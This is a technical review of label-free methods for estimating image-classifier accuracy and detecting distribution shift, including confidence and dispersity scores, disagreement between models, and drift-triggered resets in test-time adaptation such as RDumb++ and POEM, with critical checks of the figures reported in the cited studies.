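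The tests within a single class used a sample of 200 images of the base concept, so that the blueprint and the held-out test images did not overlap. The scores separated Turkish roads from Indian ones but not standing cats from sleeping ones. The result for cats is not necessarily a failure, because a classifier that recognises cats in any pose does not need to separate the two.

Two of the tested concepts, microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian form of decorative floor art, have no ImageNet class. The activation patterns varied more within each of these concepts than within cats, dogs or cars. The predicted labels were also scattered. The most common label accounted for only 15% of microscopy images with ResNet-50 and 12% with MobileNetV2. For rangoli, the figures were 22% and 14%.

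Ponde and colleagues attribute the shift between the Indian and Turkish road images to vegetation, vehicles, road markings and surroundings. But the images came from different public datasets, so they may also differ in camera, resolution or compression. The researchers did not control for these differences, which could instead explain the result. Testing a second collection from each country would help separate the effect of country from that of dataset.

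They call their findings indicative, mainly because the samples were small and the networks few. They report distributions of scores without an AUROC, a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so their results are hard to compare with the benchmarks above. They also do not compare the method with output entropy. Computing the entropy of the softmax vectors for the same road images would show whether the activations reveal a shift that is not visible in the outputs, or whether a simpler score would have been enough.

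## Predicting accuracy from confidence and dispersity

Accuracy estimation tries to measure a classifier's accuracy on new images without labels. It computes a score from the prediction matrix, in which each row is the softmax vector of one image, and the score should rise and fall with accuracy. This research compares measures of confidence, measures of dispersity and combinations of the two on the same test sets, so it tests fairly directly whether using both works better than using either alone.

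*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves that identifying a classifier's accuracy on shifted data is in general as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. No score can therefore work for every kind of shift, and every method depends on assumptions about the shift, stated or not. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, assumes covariate shift and an unchanged set of classes.

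### Scores for confidence, dispersity and both

The 2025 study by Deng and colleagues compares twelve scores. Six measure confidence, including average confidence and mean entropy with its sign reversed. Another is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced. ATC uses labelled normal images to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is 90% accurate on normal images, 90% of them exceed the threshold. If only 75% of new images exceed it, ATC estimates that the classifier is 75% accurate on the new images.

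Two scores measure dispersity. One is H(m), the entropy of the batch average, which contains the same information as batch KL from the uniform distribution. The other, class transport distance, is the share of predicted labels that would have to change for their distribution to match the reference, which the study takes to be uniform. If a three-class classifier labels every vehicle "truck", the distance is two thirds.

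The remaining four combine confidence and dispersity. Information maximisation, named after its use as a training objective, is H(m) minus mean entropy, the quantity that the earlier decomposition identified as the average KL of each softmax vector from the batch average. It can also be written as

ln K − (batch KL from uniform + mean entropy)

so it simply adds the two signals with equal weight. The nuclear norm combines them less obviously.

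### What the nuclear norm rewards

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different perpendicular directions. If all the rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. In *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the nuclear norm to train networks, because training that only reduces entropy tends to make networks assign uncertain images to the most common classes.

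They give a formula for two images and two classes. If the softmax vectors are (x, 1 − x) and (y, 1 − y), the square of the nuclear norm is

x² + (1 − x)² + y² + (1 − y)² + 2|x − y|

The squares are larger when the predictions are confident, and the last term is larger when they differ from each other. Deng and colleagues divide the nuclear norm by its largest possible value, √(min(N, K) × N) for N images and K classes, which is 2 here.

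| Softmax vectors | Mean entropy | Information maximisation | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.90 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0 | 0.51 |

Mean entropy is the same for the first and second pairs, although the classifier must be wrong about one image in the second pair if the images belong to different classes. Both combined scores are lower for the second pair. In the middle two rows, the nuclear norm ranks the confident classifier that always gives the same answer slightly above the hesitant one that separates the images, while information maximisation ranks it below.

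In the first and third rows, the nuclear norm equals the confidence. They are equal for any number of classes when the predicted labels are equally common, every image has the same confidence, and the remaining probability is divided equally among the other classes. In such cases the nuclear norm adds nothing to average confidence. It is more informative only when predictions are unevenly spread. The penalty for uneven predictions grows with the number of classes. With 10 classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label with a confidence of 0.90 scores 0.28.

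### Results by dataset and network

Deng and colleagues took fixed networks and ran each on many test sets, most of them artificially corrupted. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) each had 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The corrupted ImageNet sets are called ImageNet-C. Another collection, ImageNet-3D, has six corruptions that take depth into account, such as fog that thickens with distance. For each network, the researchers rescaled the score and the true accuracy, then fitted a straight line between them. The R² below is the share of the variation that the line explains.

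| Test sets | Network | Mean entropy | ATC | H(m) | Class transport distance | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.923 | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | RepVGG-A0 | 0.815 | 0.836 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.458 | 0.967 | 0.952 | 0.989 |
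| CUB-200 | ResNet-101 | 0.543 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| CUB-200 | PMG | 0.913 | 0.970 | 0.740 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-C | DenseNet | 0.957 | 0.977 | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.813 | 0.918 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
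| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-3D | ViT | 0.956 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet-3D | DenseNet | 0.932 | 0.989 | 0.707 | 0.881 | 0.963 | 0.977 |
| ImageNet-3D | ConvNeXt | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet-3D | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.898 | 0.989 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet-3D | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.853 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.970 |

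Information maximisation is the cleanest test of whether mean entropy and H(m) complement each other, because it combines only those two quantities. It had a higher R² than either one alone in 14 of the 16 rows. The average R² over the rows was 0.86 for mean entropy, 0.84 for H(m) and 0.94 for information maximisation. The study's printed overall averages for H(m) and information maximisation are higher and do not match its own rows. The nuclear norm averaged 0.98 and did better than mean entropy and H(m) in every row.

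On the bird test sets, H(m) alone had an R² of only 0.458 with ResNet-50, but subtracting mean entropy raised it to 0.952. Corruption probably lowers H(m) by concentrating predictions in fewer classes, and raises it by reducing confidence, which pulls the average prediction towards uniform. Subtracting mean entropy removes much of the second effect. Counting predicted labels avoids it, which would explain why class transport distance reached 0.967 on the same test sets. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, had already computed the entropy of label counts on ImageNet-C and found a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.95 for all four networks they plotted.

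Confidence alone was enough on ImageNet-3D, where ATC had the highest R² of all twelve scores with every network. ATC also beat the nuclear norm on ImageNet-C with CLIP-ConvNeXt. An operator who expects only shifts of this kind gains little from dispersity. But ATC's R² fell to 0.461 on birds with ResNet-101 and to 0.409 on ImageNet-C with ConvNeXt, and an operator cannot know beforehand whether ATC will do as poorly on a new shift.

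The ConvNeXt result needs caution because the two studies disagree. On ImageNet-C, mean entropy had an R² of 0.866 in 2023 and 0.355 in 2025, while the nuclear norm had 0.967 both times. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues divided all logits by a temperature of 0.4 before applying the softmax function, which makes predictions more confident, and found that this improved every score they compared. A different temperature for the confidence scores in 2025 could explain both the gap in mean entropy's results and the poor performance of information maximisation with ConvNeXt that year. In 2023, information maximisation's rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.982 over six ImageNet networks including ConvNeXt, so it must have been at least 0.89 for ConvNeXt. Some of the nuclear norm's advantage in the table may therefore come from weak baselines. Its lead was smaller but still clear in 2023,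 when the average R² on ImageNet-C was 0.979 for the nuclear norm, 0.924 for ATC and 0.889 for mean entropy.

A combined score can't detect confident errors that are well spread over the classes. The 2023 study gives the example of ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Networks often misclassify these photographs with high confidence, so the nuclear norm stays high and overestimates accuracy.

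### When the classes are not equally common

The dispersity scores above rest on the assumption that evenly spread predictions indicate a working classifier. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose test sets contain equal numbers of each class, but less reasonable for hospital data, where some classes are often much more common than others.

If every confidence is 1, the nuclear norm depends only on how many images receive each label. *Exploiting Radio Frequency Fingerprints for Device Identification* (2025) gives it as Σ √n_k, where n_k is the number of images with label k. With at least as many images as classes, the normalised value is

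Σ √(s_k / K)

where s_k is the share of label k. Applied to the clinic example, a perfect classifier scores 0.87 on the normal shares of 80% healthy, 5% pneumonia and 15% other. During the winter outbreak, when the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, its score rises to 0.96 even though its accuracy is 100% throughout.

Now suppose there is no outbreak, but a new scanner causes the classifier to label a quarter of the healthy patients "pneumonia". The predicted shares are again 60%, 25% and 15%, so the nuclear norm rises from 0.87 to 0.96 as before, but accuracy has fallen to 80%. Information maximisation also rises, from 0.613 to 0.938. On both measures, a failure that spreads predictions more evenly across the classes looks like an improvement.

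Deng and colleagues tested imbalance by removing images from ImageNet-C until the class sizes fell exponentially. In both studies, the combined scores remained useful when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, and became unreliable under stronger imbalance. According to the formula, a perfect classifier would score 0.99 at a ratio of 0.4 and 0.95 at a ratio of 0.1, so an accuracy estimate fitted on balanced data would be noticeably too low at the lower ratio. In the 2025 study, average confidence remained reliable at every ratio, while the two scores based on dispersity alone always did poorly.

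The 2023 study also tried a correction that estimates the class shares by inverting the confusion matrix, as Lipton and colleagues proposed. It then lowers K in the normalisation by up to 80 classes, depending on how unequal the shares are. This improved the accuracy estimates, but the limit of 80 comes from experiments on ImageNet, so another classifier would need its own constant.

The 2025 study also used the scores to rank different networks on a single test set, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. One test set, iWildCam, contains real wildlife-camera photographs and is even less balanced, with 182 classes of very different sizes. H(m) had a correlation of −0.415 there and information maximisation −0.190, so networks with more even predictions tended to be less accurate. Mean entropy reached 0.847 and the nuclear norm 0.876. On Camelyon17, whose tissue images have only two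 classes, mean entropy had a correlation of 0.167, information maximisation 0.618 and the nuclear norm 0.772. Adding dispersity with equal weight, as information maximisation does, therefore worsened the ranking on iWildCam and greatly improved it on Camelyon17.

### Replacing the even spread with a measured reference

The sum of batch KL and mean entropy no longer penalises naturally unequal classes if the uniform distribution is replaced with the clinic's class shares, measured on normal data. With a perfectly confident classifier, the sum is then 0 on normal data and 0.230 for both the outbreak and the faulty scanner. The monitor detects both changes but can't distinguish the harmless one from the harmful one. Deng and colleagues suggest adapting information maximisation to known class shares, but leave this to future work.

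Comparing predictions with measured class shares can also reveal when a classifier has swapped labels. Swapping columns of the prediction matrix does not change the nuclear norm, H(m) or information maximisation, but it raises the batch KL from the measured shares unless the swapped classes were equally common, as the sheep and goats were.

The published method closest to a KL from a measured reference uses a transport distance instead. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) assigns a label to every image so that each class has the same share as in the source data (the labelled data used to develop the classifier). Among all such assignments, the method chooses the one that minimizes the average of 1 − p(k), where p is an image's softmax vector and k is its assigned class. That minimum is the estimated error rate. If the predicted labels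 already have the right shares, the estimate equals 1 minus the average confidence.

Suppose cars, trucks and buses are equally common, but fog makes the classifier label every image "truck", with a softmax entry of 0.90 for truck and 0.05 for each of the others. Average confidence then estimates an error rate of 10%. The transport method has to assign two thirds of the images to cars and buses. It counts each of these as 0.95 of an error and each remaining image as 0.10, so it correctly estimates an error rate of 67%.

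The method uses class shares to put a lower bound on the classifier's error rate. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and the classifier labels 25% of all patients "pneumonia", at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong. Lu and colleagues call the difference between predicted and true class shares "pseudo-label shift". On corrupted CIFAR images, they found that average confidence was furthest from the true accuracy when this shift was large, so comparing predictions with known class shares is most useful when confidence is least reliable. With an added threshold on the costs, the method's accuracy estimates had up to three times lower error than those of earlier methods on eleven image and text datasets.

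The transport method assumes that the true class shares have not changed much. It correctly estimates an error rate of 20% for the faulty scanner, but it gives the same estimate for the outbreak, where every prediction is right. With a uniform reference, which Deng and colleagues use for this method, the estimated error rate for the clinic's normal data would be 47%.

Estimating the new class shares avoids the false alarm about the outbreak. But methods for doing so, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), assume that images within each class stay the same, so they could falsely indicate an outbreak when only the scanner has changed. Methods that do well under one kind of shift therefore need testing under the other. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that LEAP, an accuracy estimator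 that does well under label shift, had not been tested under covariate shift.

### From an accuracy estimate to an alarm

A score with an R² close to 1 can still be a poor detector of small accuracy losses. These experiments include severe corruptions, so accuracy varies widely between test sets, and a score can follow that variation without being precise. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the test sets, the typical error is 2.8 points for an R² of 0.98 on the same scale, and 7.5 points for an R² of 0.86. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% requires a more precise estimate than either.

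The test sets are also much larger than most monitoring batches. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues checked the effect of size on random subsets of 20% to 90% of each ImageNet-C test set, and R² stayed above 0.96. But each full set is a corrupted copy of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so even the smallest subset had 10,000. On 10,000 random images, a perfect and fully confident classifier with 1,000 equally common classes would have a normalised nuclear norm of about 0.99. On 1,000 images, the norm would be only about 0.77, because many classes would be missing and others would appear several times. A line fitted on the large sets would therefore severely underestimate the classifier's accuracy.

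Neither study reports a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. An operator could obtain one by setting a threshold from normal batches, but the scores could then rank differently than they do by R².

### Divergence between two models

Two classifiers that label the same image differently cannot both be right, so their disagreement also contains information about accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this to estimate accuracy on shifted images. For every pair in a collection of networks, it plots the rate of agreement on shifted images against the rate on normal ones. When the points lie close to a line, the networks' accuracies on the two sets tend to follow nearly the same line. Fitting the line requires no labels for the shifted images. If it has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.05, a network that is 94% accurate on normal images should be about 80% accurate on shifted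 ones.

Label agreement ignores confidence. Two networks agree if they rank the same class first, even if one gives it a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.20. Schirmer and colleagues therefore replaced label agreement with divergences between the full softmax vectors: the two-way KL described earlier, Jensen-Shannon, and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and never exceeds 1. They used all 171 pairs of 19 networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

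For their main comparison, they kept only shifts on which normal and shifted disagreement followed a line closely for every measure. This left 22 of the 180 combinations of dataset, corruption and strength. Fifteen were at the two mildest strengths, and the other seven changed only brightness or colour saturation. Hellinger distance gave the best estimates on 17 of the 22. KL beat simple label disagreement on only nine, seven of them with CIFAR-10. Some of the errors, as percentages of the true value, were:

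| Shift | Label disagreement | Hellinger | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, light fog | 2.26% | 0.70% | 1.40% |
| CIFAR-10, slight blur | 1.50% | 0.58% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-100, light fog | 0.86% | 0.50% | 0.88% |
| CIFAR-100, strong saturation | 2.37% | 4.70% | 10.36% |

Over all corruptions of CIFAR-10, Hellinger's median error was 10.2%, compared with 8.1% for label disagreement and the 19.6% reported earlier for KL. These may be estimates of different quantities, because the paper defines the error being estimated separately for each measure. For KL, it is the average of −ln p(y), where y is the correct label, so an image with a probability of 0.001 for its correct label adds 6.9 nats before averaging. For label disagreement, any mistake counts as 1. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the KL error, which may make it harder to predict.

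KL between two models detected shift only slightly better than the confidence of a single network. At the heaviest corruption, its AUROC was 83.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.9% for confidence, and 80.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.5%. A second network of similar size roughly doubles the computation, which the gain on CIFAR-10 hardly justifies. Using CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, as the second network also did little to improve KL's accuracy estimates, which were the best of any measure on one of 17 shifts.

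These estimates also depend on the line existing. Schirmer and colleagues found that it disappears as the networks' confidence becomes a worse guide to their accuracy, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that it does not hold under every shift. The follow-up *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the approach to large pretrained models, but it compares predicted labels, not softmax vectors. Deng and colleagues (2023) compared the nuclear norm with the original label-based agreement method, using a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The nuclear norm had a higher R² (0.990, compared with 0.974), even though it needs only one network.

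## Classifiers that adapt while in use

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, some keep updating their weights on the unlabelled images they receive, which is called test-time adaptation. The most common methods minimise the entropy of the classifier's predictions, so mean entropy falls whether or not the predictions improve. This makes mean entropy much less useful as a warning signal.

### Adapting by minimising entropy

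*Tent* (2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. For each batch, Tent computes the mean entropy of the predictions and changes the network slightly to lower it. It adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale each activation to a standard mean and spread, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recalculates the mean and spread from the new images and updates the scale and shift by gradient descent. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct, so a network that becomes more confident on foggy images may also become more accurate on them.

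A step that lowers the entropy of a softmax vector p pushes the logit of class k in proportion to

p(k) (ln p(k) + H(p))

which is positive for every class with a probability above exp(−H(p)). For (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), that cut-off is 0.339, so the step raises the logits of the first two classes and lowers that of the third. Further steps eventually favour the first class alone. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a wrong prediction becomes more confident in the same way as a right one.

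All images share the adjusted weights, so a change that favours "truck" on one image also tends to favour it on others. If the network labels every image "truck" with complete certainty, entropy is at its minimum of zero. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) gives an example with two equally common classes and a single input value, which is normally distributed around −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The classifier starts with the best possible boundary, at 0. Minimising entropy moves the boundary until the classifier always predicts the same class, even though the data have not shifted.

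*Tent* argued that its entropy objective did not need the limits on updates that other self-supervised methods use. Later experiments on longer streams contradict this claim.

### What collapse looks like to each measure

Researchers call this failure collapse, but define it in two ways. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a fall in accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the term for a model that assigns all inputs to a few classes. The two conditions usually occur together. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Tent was run on CIFAR-100 images whose corruption kept changing, confidence rose and the predicted labels narrowed to a few classes as accuracy fell. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports collapse to a single class,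 especially under severe shift.

The traffic camera with three equally common classes shows how the measures respond. The reference distribution is uniform, and all values are in nats.

| State of the classifier | Mean entropy | Batch KL | Average per-image KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, confidence 0.90 | 0.394 | 0 | 0.704 |
| Fog before adaptation, confidence 0.60 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Fog after successful adaptation, confidence 0.90 | 0.394 | 0 | 0.704 |
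| Fog, every vehicle labelled "truck", confidence 0.90 | 0.394 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| Fog, every vehicle labelled "truck", confidence 0.99 | 0.063 | 1.036 | 1.036 |

Mean entropy cannot distinguish successful adaptation from collapse in the third and fourth rows. It falls below its clear-weather value only in the last row, and a monitor that raises an alarm only when entropy rises would miss this drop too. Batch KL rises as soon as the predictions gather in one class. The average per-image KL misses the early collapse because, with a uniform reference, it gives the same information as mean entropy.

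Confidence is equally misleading. Lee and colleagues used average confidence, after a standard correction for overconfidence, to estimate the accuracy of networks as they adapted to 15 successive corruptions of CIFAR-100. With Tent, the estimate was off by an average of 58 percentage points. When Tent restarted from the original weights for each corruption, the estimate was off by 17 points.

Adaptation often uses small batches, which makes batch KL less useful. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 64 images, even a perfect classifier can predict at most 64 different labels. Batch KL from a uniform reference, computed from label counts, is therefore at least ln(1,000/64), or 2.75 nats. Complete collapse to one class gives 6.91 nats and is still easy to detect, but detecting its early stages would require pooling several batches.

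### The CCC benchmark and fixed resets

Press and colleagues built a benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), to test whether adaptation methods remain stable over long periods. The usual test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. That stream was too short to reveal some collapses, switched abruptly between corruptions, and varied in difficulty.

CCC applies two corruptions to every ImageNet validation image, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The stream moves from one corruption to the next by gradually weakening the first and strengthening the second. To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for each combination of corruptions and severities, using over 463 million corrupted images in total. They then chose paths through these combinations on which this accuracy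 stays close to 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). The stream contains 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each point on a path, depending on the chosen speed. The three difficulties, three speeds and three orderings of the corruptions give 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

RDumb, a simple method, adapts the network and restores its original weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Its adaptation rule comes from an earlier method, ETA, which skips images whose predictions have an entropy above 2.76 nats or whose softmax vectors are too similar to the average of earlier predictions. ETA therefore uses both uncertainty and the spread of predictions to choose which images to learn from, but this did not prevent collapse.

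| Method (ResNet-50) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty on weight changes) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recalculating the normalisation statistics alone improved accuracy, so Tent's poor results come from the entropy updates. ETA collapsed on CCC-Medium after showing no sign of this on the older, shorter stream, where its accuracy was 43.8%. EATA did not collapse with a ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer its accuracy on CCC-Medium was 38.5%, below the 42.0% of the unadapted network. RDumb reached 50.2% with the same transformer.

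Resets do little harm because ETA learns quickly. On a separate set of corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for reset intervals between 500 and 2,000 batches, but fell to 42.1% at 125 batches. Press and colleagues also considered using the size of the network's weights as a warning signal. The weights grew under entropy minimisation, but they grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed.

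The main objection to fixed resets is that they ignore the state of the model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb for sharp drops in accuracy just after each reset, and for using a fixed reset interval that is unlikely to suit every stream.

### How RDumb++ decides when to reset

RDumb++, which Mishra published in January 2026, replaces the fixed interval with a drift detector. For each prediction p, the entropy version computes H(p) and compares it with a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ, both of which give more weight to recent values. The standardised score is

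|H(p) − μ| / σ

and the network resets when the score exceeds a threshold k. For example, if entropy has recently averaged 2.0 nats with a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 2.3 gives a score of 3. With k = 2.5, this triggers a reset. A value of 1.7 does too.

The KL version replaces H(p) with D(p ‖ q), where q is a reference distribution, and keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation of this divergence. The rest of the calculation is the same.

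Each detector has two kinds of reset. A full reset restores the original weights and the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). A soft reset moves the weights part of the way back:

new weights = λ × original weights + (1 − λ) × current weights

With λ = 0.5, one soft reset halves the distance from the original weights, and three in a row leave an eighth of it.

Standardising against recent values can hide a gradual decline, because the running mean follows it. Suppose each new value has a weight of 1% in the running mean, and entropy falls by 0.001 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, entropy has fallen by 1 nat, but the running mean is only about 0.1 nats behind. If normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the typical score stays well below 2.5. A slow collapse could therefore go undetected until a random fluctuation triggers a reset. Comparing new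 values with a fixed reference from normal data avoids this.

### Results by speed

Mishra tested the four versions on CCC-Medium with a ResNet-50, using runs of one million images instead of the original 7.5 million. The accuracies below are averages over three random seeds. Lower speed numbers mean faster change.

| Speed | No adaptation | RDumb | EntropyFull | KLFull | EntropySoft | KLSoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
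| 1,000 | 15.84% | 37.41% | 43.13% | 42.68% | 40.16% | 43.35% |
| 2,000 | 17.22% | 42.71% | 44.25% | 43.53% | 40.59% | 37.77% |
| 5,000 | 17.47% | 44.71% | 45.22% | 45.03% | 44.28% | 43.82% |
| Average | 16.84% | 41.61% | 44.20% | 43.75% | 41.67% | 41.65% |

With full resets, both detectors beat RDumb at every speed. The average gain was 2.6 percentage points for entropy and 2.1 for KL, less than the 3 to 5 points given in the paper's conclusion. About three quarters of the entropy version's gain came from the fastest stream. In the original RDumb set-up, the fixed interval covers 64,000 images, which is 64 steps along the corruption path in the fastest stream (speed 1,000) but about 13 at speed 5,000. The fixed schedule may reset too rarely for the fastest stream.

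Soft resets had almost no advantage over RDumb on average. At speed 2,000, EntropySoft was 2.1 points worse than RDumb and KLSoft was 4.9 points worse, and both were slightly worse at speed 5,000. In the separate test of λ, accuracy was 44.3% at λ = 0.5, well above the average for either soft method. That figure matches EntropySoft's accuracy at speed 5,000, so the test may have used only the slowest stream.

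Mishra describes KLFull as slightly more stable across speeds, but its accuracy varied more between speeds than EntropyFull's (2.35 points against 2.09). EntropyFull was also more accurate at all three speeds. Mishra does not report variation between seeds, so it is unclear whether such small differences are meaningful.

These results are also weak evidence about how well either detector finds a shift. Mishra reports no detection rate, delay, false alarm rate or number of resets. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 80 would exceed the threshold of 2.5, and many of the resets could therefore be due to chance. A useful control would be a fixed schedule with the same average number of resets. *When to Adapt* (2026), which concerns networks that label every pixel of an image, includes a baseline of this kind. It adapts every 120 frames, an interval chosen to match the average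 number of changes found by the paper's detector.

False alarms can improve accuracy. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold of their reset method, described below, to cause more unnecessary resets, accuracy rose. They argue that interrupting updates from a batch with uneven predictions helps even when the model is working properly. Higher accuracy after switching detectors therefore does not show that the new detector recognises shifts better.

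### Whether the two scores complement each other

Mishra claims that an abrupt change, such as from fog to frost, can make KL divergence spike when entropy does not, and that the two signals are complementary. No version of RDumb++ uses both, and Mishra leaves combining them to future work. The experiments therefore compare the two signals but don't show whether using both would work better than using one.

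The answer depends on the reference q. Mishra describes it as the model's "historical expectation" but gives no formula, so the definition would have to come from the code notebook linked in the paper. If q is uniform over K classes, the two detectors are identical. This argument is not in Mishra's paper, but it follows directly from the identity D(p ‖ u) = ln K − H(p). Let μ be the running mean of entropy. The running mean of KL is then ln K − μ, provided both start from the first value and use the same weights. The difference between a new KL value and its running mean is

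(ln K − H(p)) − (ln K − μ) = μ − H(p)

which is the entropy difference with its sign reversed. Subtracting from a constant does not change a standard deviation, so σ is the same, and the absolute value removes the sign. Both scores are therefore equal at every step, and both detectors reset at the same moments. In the example above, with 1,000 classes, a rise in entropy from 2.0 to 2.3 lowers KL from 4.908 to 4.608, and both scores are 3.

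EntropyFull and KLFull differ slightly in accuracy, so either the reference was not exactly uniform or the runs differed in some other way. If the reference is a running average of recent predictions, it would still be almost uniform on CCC while the classifier works, because the images come from 1,000 equally common classes. The standardised scores would then be nearly equal, which would fit the small gap in accuracy.

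Mishra's claim can be correct when the reference is clearly uneven. Suppose the reference is (0.73, 0.135, 0.135), and a prediction changes from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Entropy stays at 0.394, but per-image KL rises from 0.089 to 1.524. With a uniform reference, per-image KL would stay at 0.704. On balanced data, a detector would need batch KL to detect that predictions have concentrated in one class, but the formula in RDumb++ scores each prediction separately.

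CCC is also unsuitable for testing the fog-to-frost claim, because its corruptions change gradually. A better test would switch corruptions abruptly at known times and count how many switches each detector finds within, say, 1,000 images. It could then compare both detectors with a combined one at the same false alarm rate.

### Entropy as a trigger for adaptation

*EmbodiTTA* (2025) reports detection figures, which are missing for RDumb++. Its method leaves the classifier unchanged until a moving average of entropy indicates a shift, which saves computation on small devices. In ten random orderings of 15 shifts on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the detector averaged 1.2 missed shifts and 0.1 false alarms per sequence. Its average delay was 459 images. A missed shift is not always a fault here, because the classifier does not need to adapt to a shift that does not harm accuracy.

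POEM, a method by Bar and colleagues, uses the entropy of normal images as a fixed reference for both detecting shift and adapting the classifier. It first measures the distribution of entropy on unlabelled normal images, then converts the entropy of each new image to u, the share of normal images with a lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in KS(conf).

POEM tests this by betting with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

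1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε, between −2 and 2, depends only on earlier images. A positive ε is a bet that entropy will be above its normal median. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the stream. The bets therefore form a sequential test. With ε = 1 and nine images in a row at u = 0.9, the wealth reaches 20.7. The bet is only on the average of u, so a change that makes some images clearer and others less clear could escape it.

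The same bet tells POEM how far to adapt. It replaces u with

½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u

and trains the network towards the entropy at that position in the normal distribution. With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the result is 0.855, so the network aims for the entropy that 85.5% of normal images fall below. If ε is 0, the target equals the current entropy and the weights do not change. Tent, by contrast, keeps reducing entropy even on normal data.

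On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 62.2% for Tent and 64.1% for EATA. With a ResNet-50, POEM reached 38.9%, EATA 38.6% and Tent 25.5%, compared with 31.4% without adaptation. On unshifted images, all methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but the methods other than POEM tended to make confidence less reliable. The main test of changing corruptions had only 15,000 images, so it is weak evidence of stability over the millions of images in CCC.

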